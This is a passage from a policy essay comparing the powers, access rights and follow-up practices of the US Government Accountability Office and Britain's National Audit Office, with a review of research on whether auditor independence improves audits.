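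The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices banks and lenders, refused to cooperate with GAO for much of 2025, while GAO was studying whether the bureau could still do its job after large staff cuts. GAO's analysts had to work from public court filings, official notices and press releases.

GAO had similar trouble with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the team that Trump set up on his first day back in office to cut costs and modernise federal software. In August 2026, GAO could not verify whether all DOGE employees had completed the steps meant to prevent conflicts of interest (Newhouse, 2026, *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE*).

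The following month GAO published the results of an 18-month audit of DOGE's access to government data at six agencies. Four gave incomplete information, and the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not engage with the audit (Bracken, *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*, 2026). Two of the six disputed GAO's authority to investigate (DiMolfetta, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, 2026). GAO could not determine how much access DOGE's staff had obtained or whether they had followed security rules.

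GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reports that the executive order creating the team told agency heads to give it "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and systems. GAO, relying on an Act of Congress, failed to get a full account of what DOGE had done with those records and systems. DOGE's temporary organisation closed on 4 July 2026, almost three months before the audit appeared. Delay can defeat an audit even if nobody refuses access outright, because the people and programmes being audited may be gone before the findings are published.

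In November GAO reported on the Department of Agriculture, which was planning to move thousands of jobs out of the Washington area and had already lost 20 per cent of its staff since December 2024. GAO's *Department of Agriculture* concludes that the extent of the department's analysis before it announced the plan is "unknown", because the department did not respond to requests for that analysis. The agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, dismissed the review as "veiled partisan shenanigans" (Heckman, *Planning behind USDA employee relocations ‘unknown,’ after agency chief rebuffs watchdog’s review*, 2026). A reader cannot tell from the report whether the department had analysed the plan carefully and resented being asked, or had done no analysis.

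It is hard to judge how widespread the problem is, because GAO does not count the audits that run into refusals. Emmanuelli Perez told NOTUS that "for most of our work, we're getting what we need". Agencies also resisted GAO before this administration. GAO complained in 2024 that President Biden's Education Department regularly delayed information about its troubled student aid form, and members of Congress had to intervene. When GAO studied the effects of a senator's long block on military promotions, none of the 12 generals, admirals and civilian defence leaders it approached would talk to its analysts. But challenging GAO's authority is more serious than responding slowly, and some agencies have now refused information that GAO used to receive without difficulty.

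GAO's leaders have advised staff to consider narrowing their requests, keep track of deadlines, and involve supervisors or members of Congress if an agency fails to respond. This advice is probably sensible while the law on standing is unsettled and the House is trying to cut GAO's budget, but it also makes access depend heavily on whether someone in Congress is willing to press the agency. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged Congress to issue subpoenas, but only the majority can do so, and the president's party holds the majority until January.

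### The British right of access

Section 8 of the National Audit Act 1983 is much shorter than the American law. It gives the Comptroller and Auditor General a right of access "at all reasonable times" to the documents a value-for-money study reasonably requires. The auditor can also demand information and explanations from anyone who holds those documents. Separate legislation from 2000 gives similar rights for auditing departments' accounts.

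Section 8 doesn't provide for a demand letter, waiting period, ministerial certificate or special lawsuit. If a department refused to hand over records, the auditor could ask a court to enforce the right of access in the ordinary way, but would more likely start with the Public Accounts Committee, which can question the department's most senior official in public. That official is personally answerable to Parliament for the department's spending and has a strong reason not to hide records before facing the committee.

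The system relies on officials taking that hearing seriously. American law gives GAO more explicit remedies, but agencies have recently ignored it anyway, which suggests that a detailed legal procedure can't replace officials' willingness to cooperate. A committee willing to question an official in public can get results in days, whereas a court dismissed Walker's case nearly 17 months after his demand letter.

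Section 8 covers only documents that the body under examination holds or controls. If a department hires a company to run a service and the company keeps the records, the auditor may be able to see them only if the department secured access in the contract.

### Intelligence and classified programmes

Auditors can have access to classified information. GAO employs people with security clearances, audits secret weapons programmes, and issues classified reports to the committees entitled to see them. It has less power to obtain intelligence records, because the president can stop it from suing for them by designating the activity as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and section 716 does not require the president to explain the designation.

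GAO stopped auditing the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in the early 1960s because the agency would not let it see enough to do the job properly. For decades afterwards, the CIA maintained that the intelligence committees of Congress, not GAO, were responsible for overseeing it. In 2010 Congress required the director of national intelligence to write rules on GAO's access. Under these rules, in force since 2011, intelligence agencies are to cooperate with GAO in general but normally withhold information about core work such as collecting and analysing intelligence. GAO has found it easier to examine peripheral matters such as security clearances and the use of contractors.

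This restriction protects intelligence agencies from competent scrutiny as well as from leaks. The arguments for it are that a leak could get people killed and that the intelligence committees already have access. But those committees have small staffs, and their members have many other duties. They could ask cleared auditors to do the detailed work and keep the results as secret as everything else they receive.

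Britain gives its public auditor more access to its intelligence agencies. The Comptroller and Auditor General audits their accounts, and the laws governing the agencies allow them to disclose information to the auditor under arrangements that a minister approves. Parliament sees much less. The published accounts combine the agencies' spending and leave out most of the detail.

An auditor who can see secret files may be able to report their contents to very few people. During the 1970s, successive British governments spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade of the country's nuclear missiles, and did not disclose the programme to Parliament until 1980. The Public Accounts Committee, which was supposed to examine such spending, did not know about the programme and so could not question officials about it.

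Both problems could arise if a government built AGI itself. If a president designated the project as intelligence work, GAO could ask for its records but not sue for them. If auditors did get access, they might be able to report only to a few cleared legislators.

### Contractors and other private companies

GAO can subpoena private companies, but only for records it already has the right to see under another law or by the company's agreement. If a company disobeys, GAO can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. A company can decline if no law or agreement gives GAO access to its records.

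GAO's access to company records comes mainly from government contracts. Federal law lets it examine a contractor's records if they relate directly to certain kinds of contract. Merck had sold drugs to the government at fixed prices, and GAO wanted to know what they had cost the company. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed GAO to inspect records of direct costs, such as manufacturing, but not records of research, marketing, distribution and administrative costs unless Merck had charged them to the particular contract. A drug company may spend far more on those activities than on making the drugs, so GAO could see part of the cost but could not work out whether the price was fair.

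Congress can grant GAO wider access when it gives out aid. During the coronavirus pandemic, it let GAO examine the records of private recipients of federal aid, interview their staff and inspect their premises (the U.S. Code's *General Duties and Powers* reproduces the provision). GAO gained this right when a company accepted the money, and it did not have to show that each record belonged to a particular contract.

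In Britain too, ministers can by order make the Comptroller and Auditor General the auditor of a body, including a company, that performs public functions or gets most of its money from public funds. The 2011 Act made this simpler for companies by letting the order take effect unless either House of Parliament votes to annul it. The government still decides whether to make the order, and it cannot make one for an ordinary private firm.

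Under these rules, an AGI developer that sold the government access to its models at a fixed price would probably have to show GAO very little. GAO might be able to see the developer's billing records under the contract, but under the reasoning in *Merck* it could not see the developer's research, including the training and safety tests an auditor would most want to examine. A developer that received no government money would not have to show GAO anything. New legislation could change this, and the pandemic law is a better model than the contract rules because it covered staff and premises as well as accounts.

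### The Federal Reserve

Congress has sometimes deliberately barred its auditor from examining parts of an institution's work. Under section 714 of title 31, GAO may audit the Federal Reserve but not its monetary policy decisions, its dealings with foreign central banks, or its staff's internal discussions of those subjects. For example, GAO can examine how the Federal Reserve supervises banks but not why it raised interest rates.

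After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress ordered GAO to carry out a one-time audit of the Federal Reserve's emergency loans, which had peaked at more than $1 trillion. GAO's 2011 report recommended stronger rules on conflicts of interest and better documentation of lending decisions. Congress also gave GAO a continuing right to audit how some later lending programmes operate.

Campaigners led by the congressman Ron Paul wanted to go further and remove the monetary policy exemption. The House passed bills to do so in 2012 and 2014, but the Senate did not. Supporters argue that an institution with so much power over the economy should not be able to choose what its auditor sees. Opponents reply that an outside firm already audits the Federal Reserve's financial statements, and that a full GAO audit would let politicians pressure the Fed to keep interest rates low.

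The opponents' worry is more convincing because congressional committees can request GAO audits. A committee could do so after every unpopular rate rise, and the central bank's staff would have to justify each decision to an office whose budget comes from the same politicians. The danger would be smaller if GAO chose its own subjects, as the British auditor does. Even so, when Parliament opened the Bank of England to value-for-money studies in 2016, it barred the auditor from questioning the merits of the Bank's policies.

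## What happens after the auditor reports

An auditor with a secure job, enough money and full access to records still cannot make a department change anything. Both offices publish what they find, and departments and legislators decide what to do. Britain then relies mainly on a public hearing, while the United States relies more on GAO staff, who spend years checking whether agencies have done what GAO recommended.

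### A British report, from draft to reply

Before the NAO publishes a value-for-money report, it sends the department a draft, and the two sides work through it until they agree on the facts. The department cannot veto the conclusions. Officials who have accepted the facts are not supposed to dispute them in front of MPs, so the hearing can concentrate on why things went wrong. The drawback is that the department gets several weeks to argue privately for milder wording, and readers never see what changed as a result.

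After the NAO publishes a report, the Public Accounts Committee decides whether to take it up. The NAO published 61 value-for-money reports in the year to March 2026 and supported 57 committee sessions, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). The main witness is usually the audited department's top official. The committee then publishes its own report and recommendations, and the government normally replies within about two months in a document called a Treasury Minute.

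A recent case concerned late accounts. The NAO's *Audit insights* (2026), published in January, drew lessons from its audits of about 400 public bodies. Only 64 per cent of the accounts it audited had been ready before Parliament's summer break in 2025, and MPs cannot question officials about accounts they have not seen. The Public Accounts Committee (2026) held its hearing on 19 March, where James Bowler, the Treasury's permanent secretary, promised that 70 per cent of the next year's accounts would be out before the summer break.

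The Public Accounts Committee published *NAO financial audit insights 2024–25* (2026) on 22 May. It asked the Treasury to give public bodies more help in meeting the target, and to write to the committee with an explanation if those bodies missed it. It also wanted a report within a year on departments whose accounts the auditor had qualified.

The hearing turned a general complaint into a public promise of 70 per cent by a set deadline. But the promise was modest, because the NAO's target for the summer of 2025 had also been 70 per cent.

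In a Treasury Minute, the government says whether it agrees with each recommendation and gives an actual or expected date for carrying it out. One reply in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* concerns the Ministry of Defence, which exceeded one of its spending limits for 2024–25. The committee recommended that Parliament provide the extra £2.56 billion through an "Excess Vote", which approves overspending afterwards. The government agreed, and recorded the recommendation as implemented in March 2026. The money was "non-budget expenditure", a category that usually covers accounting adjustments rather than extra cash, so this was probably not a scandal. But a department has little reason to reject a recommendation that approves what it has already done.

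### An American report and its recommendations

GAO also sends its draft to the agency, which normally has up to 30 days to comment. The two sides don't have to agree on the facts. GAO usually prints the agency's comments with its own response, so readers can see any disagreement. An agency cannot hold up publication by not replying. If the report contains recommendations, the head of the agency has 180 days to tell Congress in writing what the agency has done or plans to do about them.

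Congress has no committee that works through GAO's reports week after week, as the Public Accounts Committee does in Britain. GAO's senior staff testify when a committee invites them. They did so 46 times in fiscal year 2025, against a target of 90. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* attributes the shortfall partly to committees holding fewer hearings.

GAO therefore does much of the follow-up itself. Its staff check each open recommendation at least once a year by interviewing officials or examining documents. A senior executive and a separate quality office review every recommendation that staff want to mark as implemented, and partial implementation does not count. Anyone can look up the status of open recommendations in a public database. GAO also writes to department heads about the recommendations it considers most urgent, and sent 31 such letters in fiscal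 year 2025.

In early 2021, for example, GAO reported that the Small Business Administration (SBA) lacked adequate controls against fraud in its pandemic disaster loans, and recommended an oversight plan. The SBA introduced automated screening and checked applicants against tax records. In July 2025 GAO concluded that the new controls had saved $16.6 billion by stopping loans to ineligible or fraudulent applicants. That was more than a quarter of the savings GAO claimed that year.

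### Recommendations carried out and savings claimed

| | NAO | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 96% accepted or partly accepted in the six years to March 2025 | 77% of those made in fiscal year 2020 fully implemented by September 2025 |
| Latest savings claimed | £2.6 billion (2025) | $62.5 billion (fiscal year 2026) |
| Savings claimed a year earlier | £5.3 billion (2024) | $62.7 billion (fiscal year 2025) |
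| Savings per unit of the office's own spending | £24 (2025) | $68 (fiscal year 2025) |

The two percentages in the first row measure different things. A recommendation counts towards the British 96 per cent even if the department never finishes the work or accepts only the easy half of it.

GAO's 77 per cent is a stricter measure, but it is higher than the previous year's 70 per cent because in 2025 GAO began counting what agencies had done within five years instead of four. Both figures describe the recommendations GAO made in fiscal year 2020, of which agencies had fully implemented 70 per cent after four years and 77 per cent after five. Allowing more time is reasonable for complicated reforms, but the increase does not show whether agencies have become more cooperative.

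GAO has also made more than 1,150 recommendations to Congress since 2000. By April 2026 it had closed nearly 80 per cent of them, and 277 remained open. Not all of the closed recommendations were carried out, because GAO also closes those it no longer expects anyone to act on.

The NAO's savings fell by half in one year, from the £5.3 billion in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* (2025). This doesn't show that the quality of its audits fell by as much, because a few large items dominate the total and the NAO may count a benefit years after the audit that led to it.

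### How the offices count savings

The NAO counts a saving only if its work helped to cause it, the benefit has already occurred, and there is reliable evidence of its value. It then claims 100 per cent of the saving if the department would not otherwise have acted, 50 per cent if the department already knew of the problem and may have intended to act, and 25 per cent if the NAO only added momentum to work already under way. The audited body is supposed to confirm that the figures are reasonable.

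To claim that GAO's work produced a financial benefit, its staff must document the cause-and-effect link and subtract the cost of making the change. They normally take their estimates from outside sources, such as the audited agency or the Congressional Budget Office. They can usually claim up to five years of benefits from one change. Two additional reviewers examine any claim of $500 million or more.

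The weak point in both methods is estimating what would have happened without the audit, which nobody can observe. Suppose a department would have cut £80 million of waste on its own, and a critical report pushes it to cut £100 million. The report's real effect is £20 million, but under the NAO's rules, auditors who thought the department already knew about the problem would claim half of the total, or £50 million.

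The pandemic loans raise the same problem. Fraud in that programme was front-page news, so the Small Business Administration might have introduced tax checks without GAO's advice, perhaps a few months later. If so, GAO would deserve credit only for the fraud prevented in those months.

Auditors can sometimes estimate the effect of their advice with a rough comparison. The NAO claimed that its advice saved £443 million by reducing fraud and error in schemes to help with energy bills, based on a comparison with similar government schemes. This is better than a guess, but the schemes may have differed in other ways, such as how easily a fraudster could apply.

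The British Treasury openly disputed two of the NAO's claims of financial benefit for 2025, worth £464 million and £171 million. Both concerned cuts to tax reliefs, and the Treasury refused to confirm the claims because Parliament had made the cuts through an Act. The NAO counted them anyway, arguing that its work over several years had informed the change. The two claims make up 24 per cent of the year's total. Without them, the NAO would have claimed about £18 for every £1 it spent, still above its target of £15.

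Auditors can influence a law, but so do ministers, economists and the government's need for money, and no formula can divide the credit between them. Calling the result a "saving" also overstates the benefit in this case, because the money the Treasury gained came from taxpayers.

A similar question applies to some of GAO's largest items. For fiscal year 2026, GAO counted $10.1 billion because the Department of Energy had more authority to make loans than it was expected to use, and Congress reduced that authority. If the projection was right, the department might never have lent much of the money.

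The totals also leave out the benefits of deterrence. If an official drops a wasteful contract because an auditor might examine it, the audit office has no recommendation to track and no saving to record. This effect may be larger than all the benefits in the published figures, or very small. The offices' reviewers, and the accounting firm that checks the NAO's claims, can confirm that staff followed the rules, but they can't show what would have happened without the audit offices.

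### The Impoundment Control Act

Most of these recommendations concern problems that departments have some interest in fixing. GAO's findings on impoundment are a harder test, because GAO is telling the president's own budget office that it has broken the law by doing what the president wanted.

Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974, after President Richard Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars on programmes he opposed. A president who wants to cancel funding must now send Congress a "special message" asking it to rescind the funds. He may withhold them for up to 45 days while Congress considers the request. If Congress has not passed a bill by then, he must release the money. He may also delay spending within the year for a few practical reasons, but not because he dislikes the programme.

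Under the Act, GAO reviews each special message and reports to Congress on the facts and the law. If a president withholds money without sending a message, GAO must report that too. If the executive fails to release money when the Act requires it, the Comptroller General can sue in the federal court in Washington. Before suing, the Comptroller General must explain the reasons to both chambers and wait 25 days on which Congress is in session.

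GAO has filed only one such suit in more than fifty years. In 1975 Elmer Staats, then Comptroller General, sued for the release of about $264 million in housing money. President Gerald Ford's administration released the money before the court ruled, so the court never decided whether an officer of Congress can constitutionally bring such a suit, a question that *Bowsher v. Synar* later made harder.

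Agencies have sometimes complied with a GAO finding without being sued. In December 2017, during Trump's first term, GAO concluded that the Department of Energy had wrongly withheld $91 million from its research agency, and the department released the money.

### The findings of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, GAO concluded that an agency had illegally withheld grants for electric vehicle chargers. That summer, it reached the same conclusion about money for Head Start preschools, medical research, and museums and libraries.

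The most direct challenge to the 1974 Act is the "pocket rescission", in which the president asks Congress to cancel money so late that it expires before the 45 days are over. Most one-year appropriations expire on 30 September. In August 2025 Trump used a pocket rescission, the first in nearly 50 years, to block $4.9 billion in foreign aid (Freking 2026, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*).

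He did it again on 25 September 2026, five days before the end of the fiscal year, when the House was in recess until after the elections. The message covered $810 million in 11 accounts. Most of that, $567 million, was for refugee resettlement, according to *Trump's $810 Million in Funding Cuts Are Unconstitutional* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026).

GAO replied the following Tuesday, with one day left. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, a letter to the leaders of both chambers, concluded that the president could not withhold the money past its expiry date. The Act permits only a temporary delay and requires the president to make the money available unless Congress completes a bill to rescind it. GAO took no position on whether the programmes were worthwhile.

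The White House argues that pocket rescissions are lawful because the Act does not expressly prohibit them. The Act does not say how late in the fiscal year a president may send a special message. But if the White House were right, a president could wait until the middle of August and cancel any unspent money due to expire that September, without a vote in either chamber. The 45-day limit would have no effect in the last six weeks of every fiscal year. Congress is unlikely to have intended this in a law it passed to stop presidents from cancelling spending on their own.

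### OMB's reply

Russell Vought, OMB's director, dismissed the letter the same day. He wrote that GAO had become "hyper partisan" and that it decided legal questions according to whether a Democrat was in the White House. Krawzak reports that the administration also repeats OMB's old argument that GAO has no authority over the executive.

The best evidence for the charge of partisanship is GAO's 2021 decision on President Joe Biden's pause in border wall spending. GAO found no violation because the delays came from planning and legal reviews rather than an attempt to cancel the money. Many Republicans thought GAO would have been less lenient with Trump.

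But GAO has also found against Democratic presidents. In 2014 it concluded that President Obama's Defense Department had broken the law by paying to transfer five Guantánamo prisoners without notifying Congress in advance. The next year it found that his Environmental Protection Agency had produced "covert propaganda" for a water rule. GAO also took the same view of pocket rescissions in 2018, in an opinion for the House Budget Committee, which Republicans then controlled. This record does not fit Vought's description, though it doesn't prove that every GAO decision is fair.

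The administration's argument about authority is stronger, but insufficient. GAO's opinions do not bind the executive, and OMB may disagree with them. But the 1974 Act still binds OMB, and GAO's inability to enforce its reading of the Act doesn't make that reading wrong.

### What Congress and the courts did

Appropriators from both parties condemned the 2026 cancellation. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, was among those who promised to fight it, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). Democrats tried to write tighter conditions into the next spending bills. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said many senators agreed with some of the cuts but that the president's method would probably lead to litigation. He expected the courts to decide the matter.

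The courts had already considered the question without settling it. When aid groups sued over the foreign aid cancelled in 2025, the Supreme Court let the administration withhold the money while the case continued. The Court wrote in a brief order that the administration had "made a sufficient showing" that the law did not allow the groups to sue, and that the possible harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs seemed to outweigh the harm to the groups. It added that this was not a final decision on the merits.

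*Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, presents GAO, members of both parties and the courts as agreeing that the administration's actions are illegal. Lower courts have ruled against some of the withholding, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether pocket rescissions are lawful.

The Court's concern about foreign affairs would matter little in a case about domestic spending, such as the money cancelled in 2026. The other reason could matter much more. If people who lose money through an impoundment cannot sue under the 1974 Act, the Comptroller General may be the only person who can. But GAO could hardly have sued in time, because the money expired five days after the special message and the Act makes GAO wait 25 days before suing. The House's spending bill would also require both chambers to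 approve a suit first.

Congress could pass a short amendment to stop a president from withholding money until it expires. It could forbid special messages in the last months of the fiscal year, keep money available for as long as a dispute lasts, or let GAO sue at once when funds are about to expire. Each change would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A more practical method is to make more appropriations last for two years or longer, because a president cannot block spending by waiting until the end of September if the money does not expire then. Congress can do this in spending bills, which the president also needs.

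### A correct finding without a majority behind it

GAO's letter achieved very little in the short term. Roll Call judged it unlikely to have any practical effect unless GAO went to court. The finding against the 2025 cancellation had not stopped the administration from using the same method a year later. An agency that sees OMB ignore GAO without penalty also has less reason to worry about GAO's findings on its own conduct.

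The letter did give Republicans a way to object to the cancellation without defending the programmes. A senator who wanted to cut refugee resettlement could still say that Congress had to make the cut, which is close to what Thune said. That argument is useful to a party divided between its policy aims and its power over spending, but only if some of its members want to make it.

A finding also remains on record after the majority changes. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January will have a detailed legal account of each withholding to use in hearings and in negotiations over spending bills. They will not be able to recover most of the expired money, so the findings will not help the families and organisations that were due to receive it.

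A British auditor would also struggle against a government whose majority stood by it. But in Britain, if a department's top official believes a minister's spending decision is irregular or poor value, the official must ask for a written direction before carrying it out. The direction goes to the Comptroller and Auditor General, and the government normally publishes it. The minister therefore has to take responsibility in writing, often before the money is spent, and the Public Accounts Committee has a specific decision to ask about. The official must still obey the direction, and a Commons majority that approves of the decision can leave it in place.

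## Evidence on whether independence makes audits work

The savings that GAO and the NAO claim cannot show whether independence improves audits, because there is no similar but less independent office to compare either one with. Researchers have found usable comparisons among Indian factories, Italian municipalities and American states. The strongest evidence supports preventing audited bodies from choosing their own auditors, and weaker evidence supports banning reappointment. There is very little evidence either way on long terms, strict removal rules or ties to a legislature.

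### A trial with Indian factories

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the court barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports.

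The regulator, the plants and the auditors all came to regard the reports as unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one would typically have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the two industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 233 came under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

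- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a negotiated fee from the plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to remeasure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

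Towards the end of the trial, the engineers also remeasured emissions at a sample of plants still audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit on suspended particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, which made plants look compliant without being low enough to raise suspicion.

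| Share of readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |

("Just below" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.)

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though some auditors clearly still misreported their figures. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. Auditors with the same training and scruples reported differently when the plant no longer chose and paid them, so the trial did not just attract more honest auditors. The House committee had made the same argument about the president's auditors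 in 1921.

About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from a research network that runs randomised trials, puts the reduction at 28 per cent for air and water pollution together. But nearly all of the improvement was in water, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old rules also account for part of the gap, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1 per cent of readings are capped.

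The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Most of the cleaning up happened at the dirtiest plants, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. It usually threatened closure or cut off the power when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but seldom did so when a plant was slightly over, so those plants had little to fear from an honest report.

### What the trial cannot separate

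Duflo and her colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so their result does not show how much each part contributed. Testing every combination would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too small for a reliable answer. The parts also depend on one another. If a central office assigns auditors but nobody rechecks their work, a plant can still bribe its auditor. Rechecking by engineers doesn't stop a reputation for leniency from bringing in business if plants choose their own auditors. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling has a reason to invent readings, no matter who pays the fee.

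Two comparisons, neither of them randomized, suggest that rewards for accuracy and rechecking each had effects of their own. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors working under the old rules also became more accurate after the engineers had visited one of their plants.

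The 80 per cent therefore does not measure the effect of independence alone. Independence removes an auditor's reason to flatter the client, but an independent auditor can still be lazy, and the rechecks were meant to catch that.

Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and introduced them across the state in 2015, with software that assigns auditors at random and a fixed fee that the plant pays. 3ie, which helped fund the trial, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that four years later outside experts were still not rechecking readings on site, the part of the trial's design most likely to catch a bribed auditor. Gujarat therefore adopted a package that the trial had not tested.

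In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules, which apply nationally. They require random assignment of auditors but leave audit fees to later guidelines. They still list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company) among an auditor's duties. If companies can use that clause to pick their own auditors, the old conflict of interest will return.

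### Drawing auditors by lot in Italy

Auditing smoke readings is very different from auditing a government's accounts. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) is the closest study of public money, and it examines a reform of how Italian municipalities get their auditors.

Every Italian municipality must have its budget reviewed by a professional accountant, or by a board of three in the larger ones. These auditors also advise on the budget before the council adopts it. The council, where the mayor always has a majority, used to choose the auditor for a three-year term and could renew the appointment once. In August 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government ended this system and had local offices of the interior ministry draw names at random from a list of qualified accountants.

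Each municipality switched when its current auditor's term ran out, between the end of 2012 and 2015. Mayors could not change those dates, so Vannutelli could compare municipalities that had switched with similar ones that had not yet. Her sample covered 5,603 municipalities from 2007 to 2015.

Under the old system, 57 per cent of auditors got a second term, nearly a third lived in the municipality they audited, and 7 per cent shared a surname with a local politician. Random selection reduced each figure to about 1 per cent.

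Municipal budgets improved as soon as the new auditors arrived. The budget balance rose by about €16 per resident, or 8 per cent, and debt repayments rose by a similar proportion. Property tax revenue rose by more than 20 per cent, apparently because mayors began to pursue owners whose evasion they had tolerated. Municipalities did not cut spending. The effects were larger where the old auditor had been a local resident and where the municipality's finances had been poor.

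This is good evidence that the choice of auditor affects how a government behaves. It is less direct than the Gujarat evidence on whether reports became more accurate, because nobody audited the same budgets a second time. The new auditors may have been stricter rather than more accurate, and a national government worried about debt wanted strictness. Vannutelli also found no average effect on debts that municipalities ran up outside their authorised budgets, and such debts are among the clearest signs of bad practice.

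One of Vannutelli's comparisons is relevant to the rule that neither the Comptroller General nor the Comptroller and Auditor General can serve twice. Some municipalities replaced a first-term auditor, who could still hope for renewal, and others replaced a second-term auditor, who could not. The reform had significantly larger effects in the first group, as one would expect if the hope of renewal had been making auditors lenient. Vannutelli calls the evidence suggestive, which seems right, because mayors had decided whom to renew and the two groups of municipalities may have differed in other ways.

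The old Italian system also shows the limits of protection from dismissal. A council could not remove its auditor during the three-year term without proving a breach of duty, yet budgets improved once mayors stopped choosing the auditors. Job security seems to do less for independence when the audited body has picked the auditor and can offer another term.

In December 2019, after seven years of random selection, the larger municipalities regained the right to choose the head of their audit board. Audited bodies have a lasting interest in recovering this power.

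### Whether audits change conduct at all

Even an honest audit is of little use if it doesn't change what people do. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether audits change behaviour in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. The government normally audited about 4 per cent of such projects. In about half of the villages, Olken arranged for every project to be audited and told the people in charge beforehand. He then had independent engineers estimate what each road should have cost, and counted the difference from the official cost as missing money.

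Making an audit certain reduced missing spending from 27.7 per cent to 19.2 per cent. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* notes that people often considered the auditing agency corrupt. An audit office can evidently do some good even if it falls far short of the Mexico Declaration. But the agency was independent in the sense that the Gujarat trial tested, because the village officials neither hired nor paid it.

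Olken also invited more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but this had little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that wider participation reduced missing money, but only in villages without an audit. They attribute this to people making less effort to watch officials when they believe an auditor is already doing so. If they are right, an audit partly replaces scrutiny that would have happened anyway.

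Brazil ran a larger programme from 2003 to 2015, choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), compared municipalities whose audits came out before the 2004 local elections with equally corrupt ones whose audits came out afterwards. Voters were less likely to re-elect corrupt mayors when the audits came out before the election, especially where a local radio station could spread the news.

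Some municipalities came up in the lottery more than once, so researchers could also test whether an earlier audit had a lasting effect. Avis, Ferraz and Finan found that it reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made legal action 20 per cent more likely (*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, 2018). They estimate that most of the reduction came from fear of penalties other than losing an election, such as prosecution. Their data covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to Varella's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* (2020). The effect looks small beside the one Olken found in Indonesia, but he measured how officials behave when they know an audit is coming, not how they behave after one.

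Audits may also have improved how Brazilian municipalities were run. Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2020), in *Audits and the Quality of Government*, found that audited municipalities provided the same level of services with fewer staff and used less discretion in hiring.

The Italian reform offers a rare measure of deterrence, which GAO's and the NAO's savings figures leave out. Municipalities near one that had already switched began to improve their budgets before they switched themselves, and their improvement was about 60 per cent as large as that of municipalities with a new auditor.

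In Indonesia, Brazil and Italy, though, a higher level of government backed the auditors. A Brazilian mayor could expect federal auditors' findings to reach a prosecutor the mayor did not control. By contrast, GAO audits the top of the executive branch, and the attorney general works for the president. These studies are therefore better evidence of how audits affect local officials than of how they affect a national government.

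### Comparing American states

The United States has about fifty state audit offices, which operate under different rules. Schelker (2012), in *The influence of auditor term length and term limits*, compared those rules with the states' bond ratings, a rough measure of financial health. Ratings were higher where a term limit prevented the auditor from serving again. The length of each term had no clear effect.

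An earlier draft, Schelker's *Auditors and Corporate Governance*, linked both short and very long terms to lower ratings. That result weakens in the later version, so it is a poor guide to whether an auditor should serve eight, ten or fifteen years. The finding on term limits is more consistent and fits the Italian evidence on renewal.

The link between auditor term limits and bond ratings is still a correlation. A state whose voters insist on careful finances may adopt term limits for its auditor and also borrow prudently, without either causing the other. Bond ratings also depend on a state's economy and existing debts, over which an auditor has little influence. Research on how states choose and remove their auditors has not produced a clear result.

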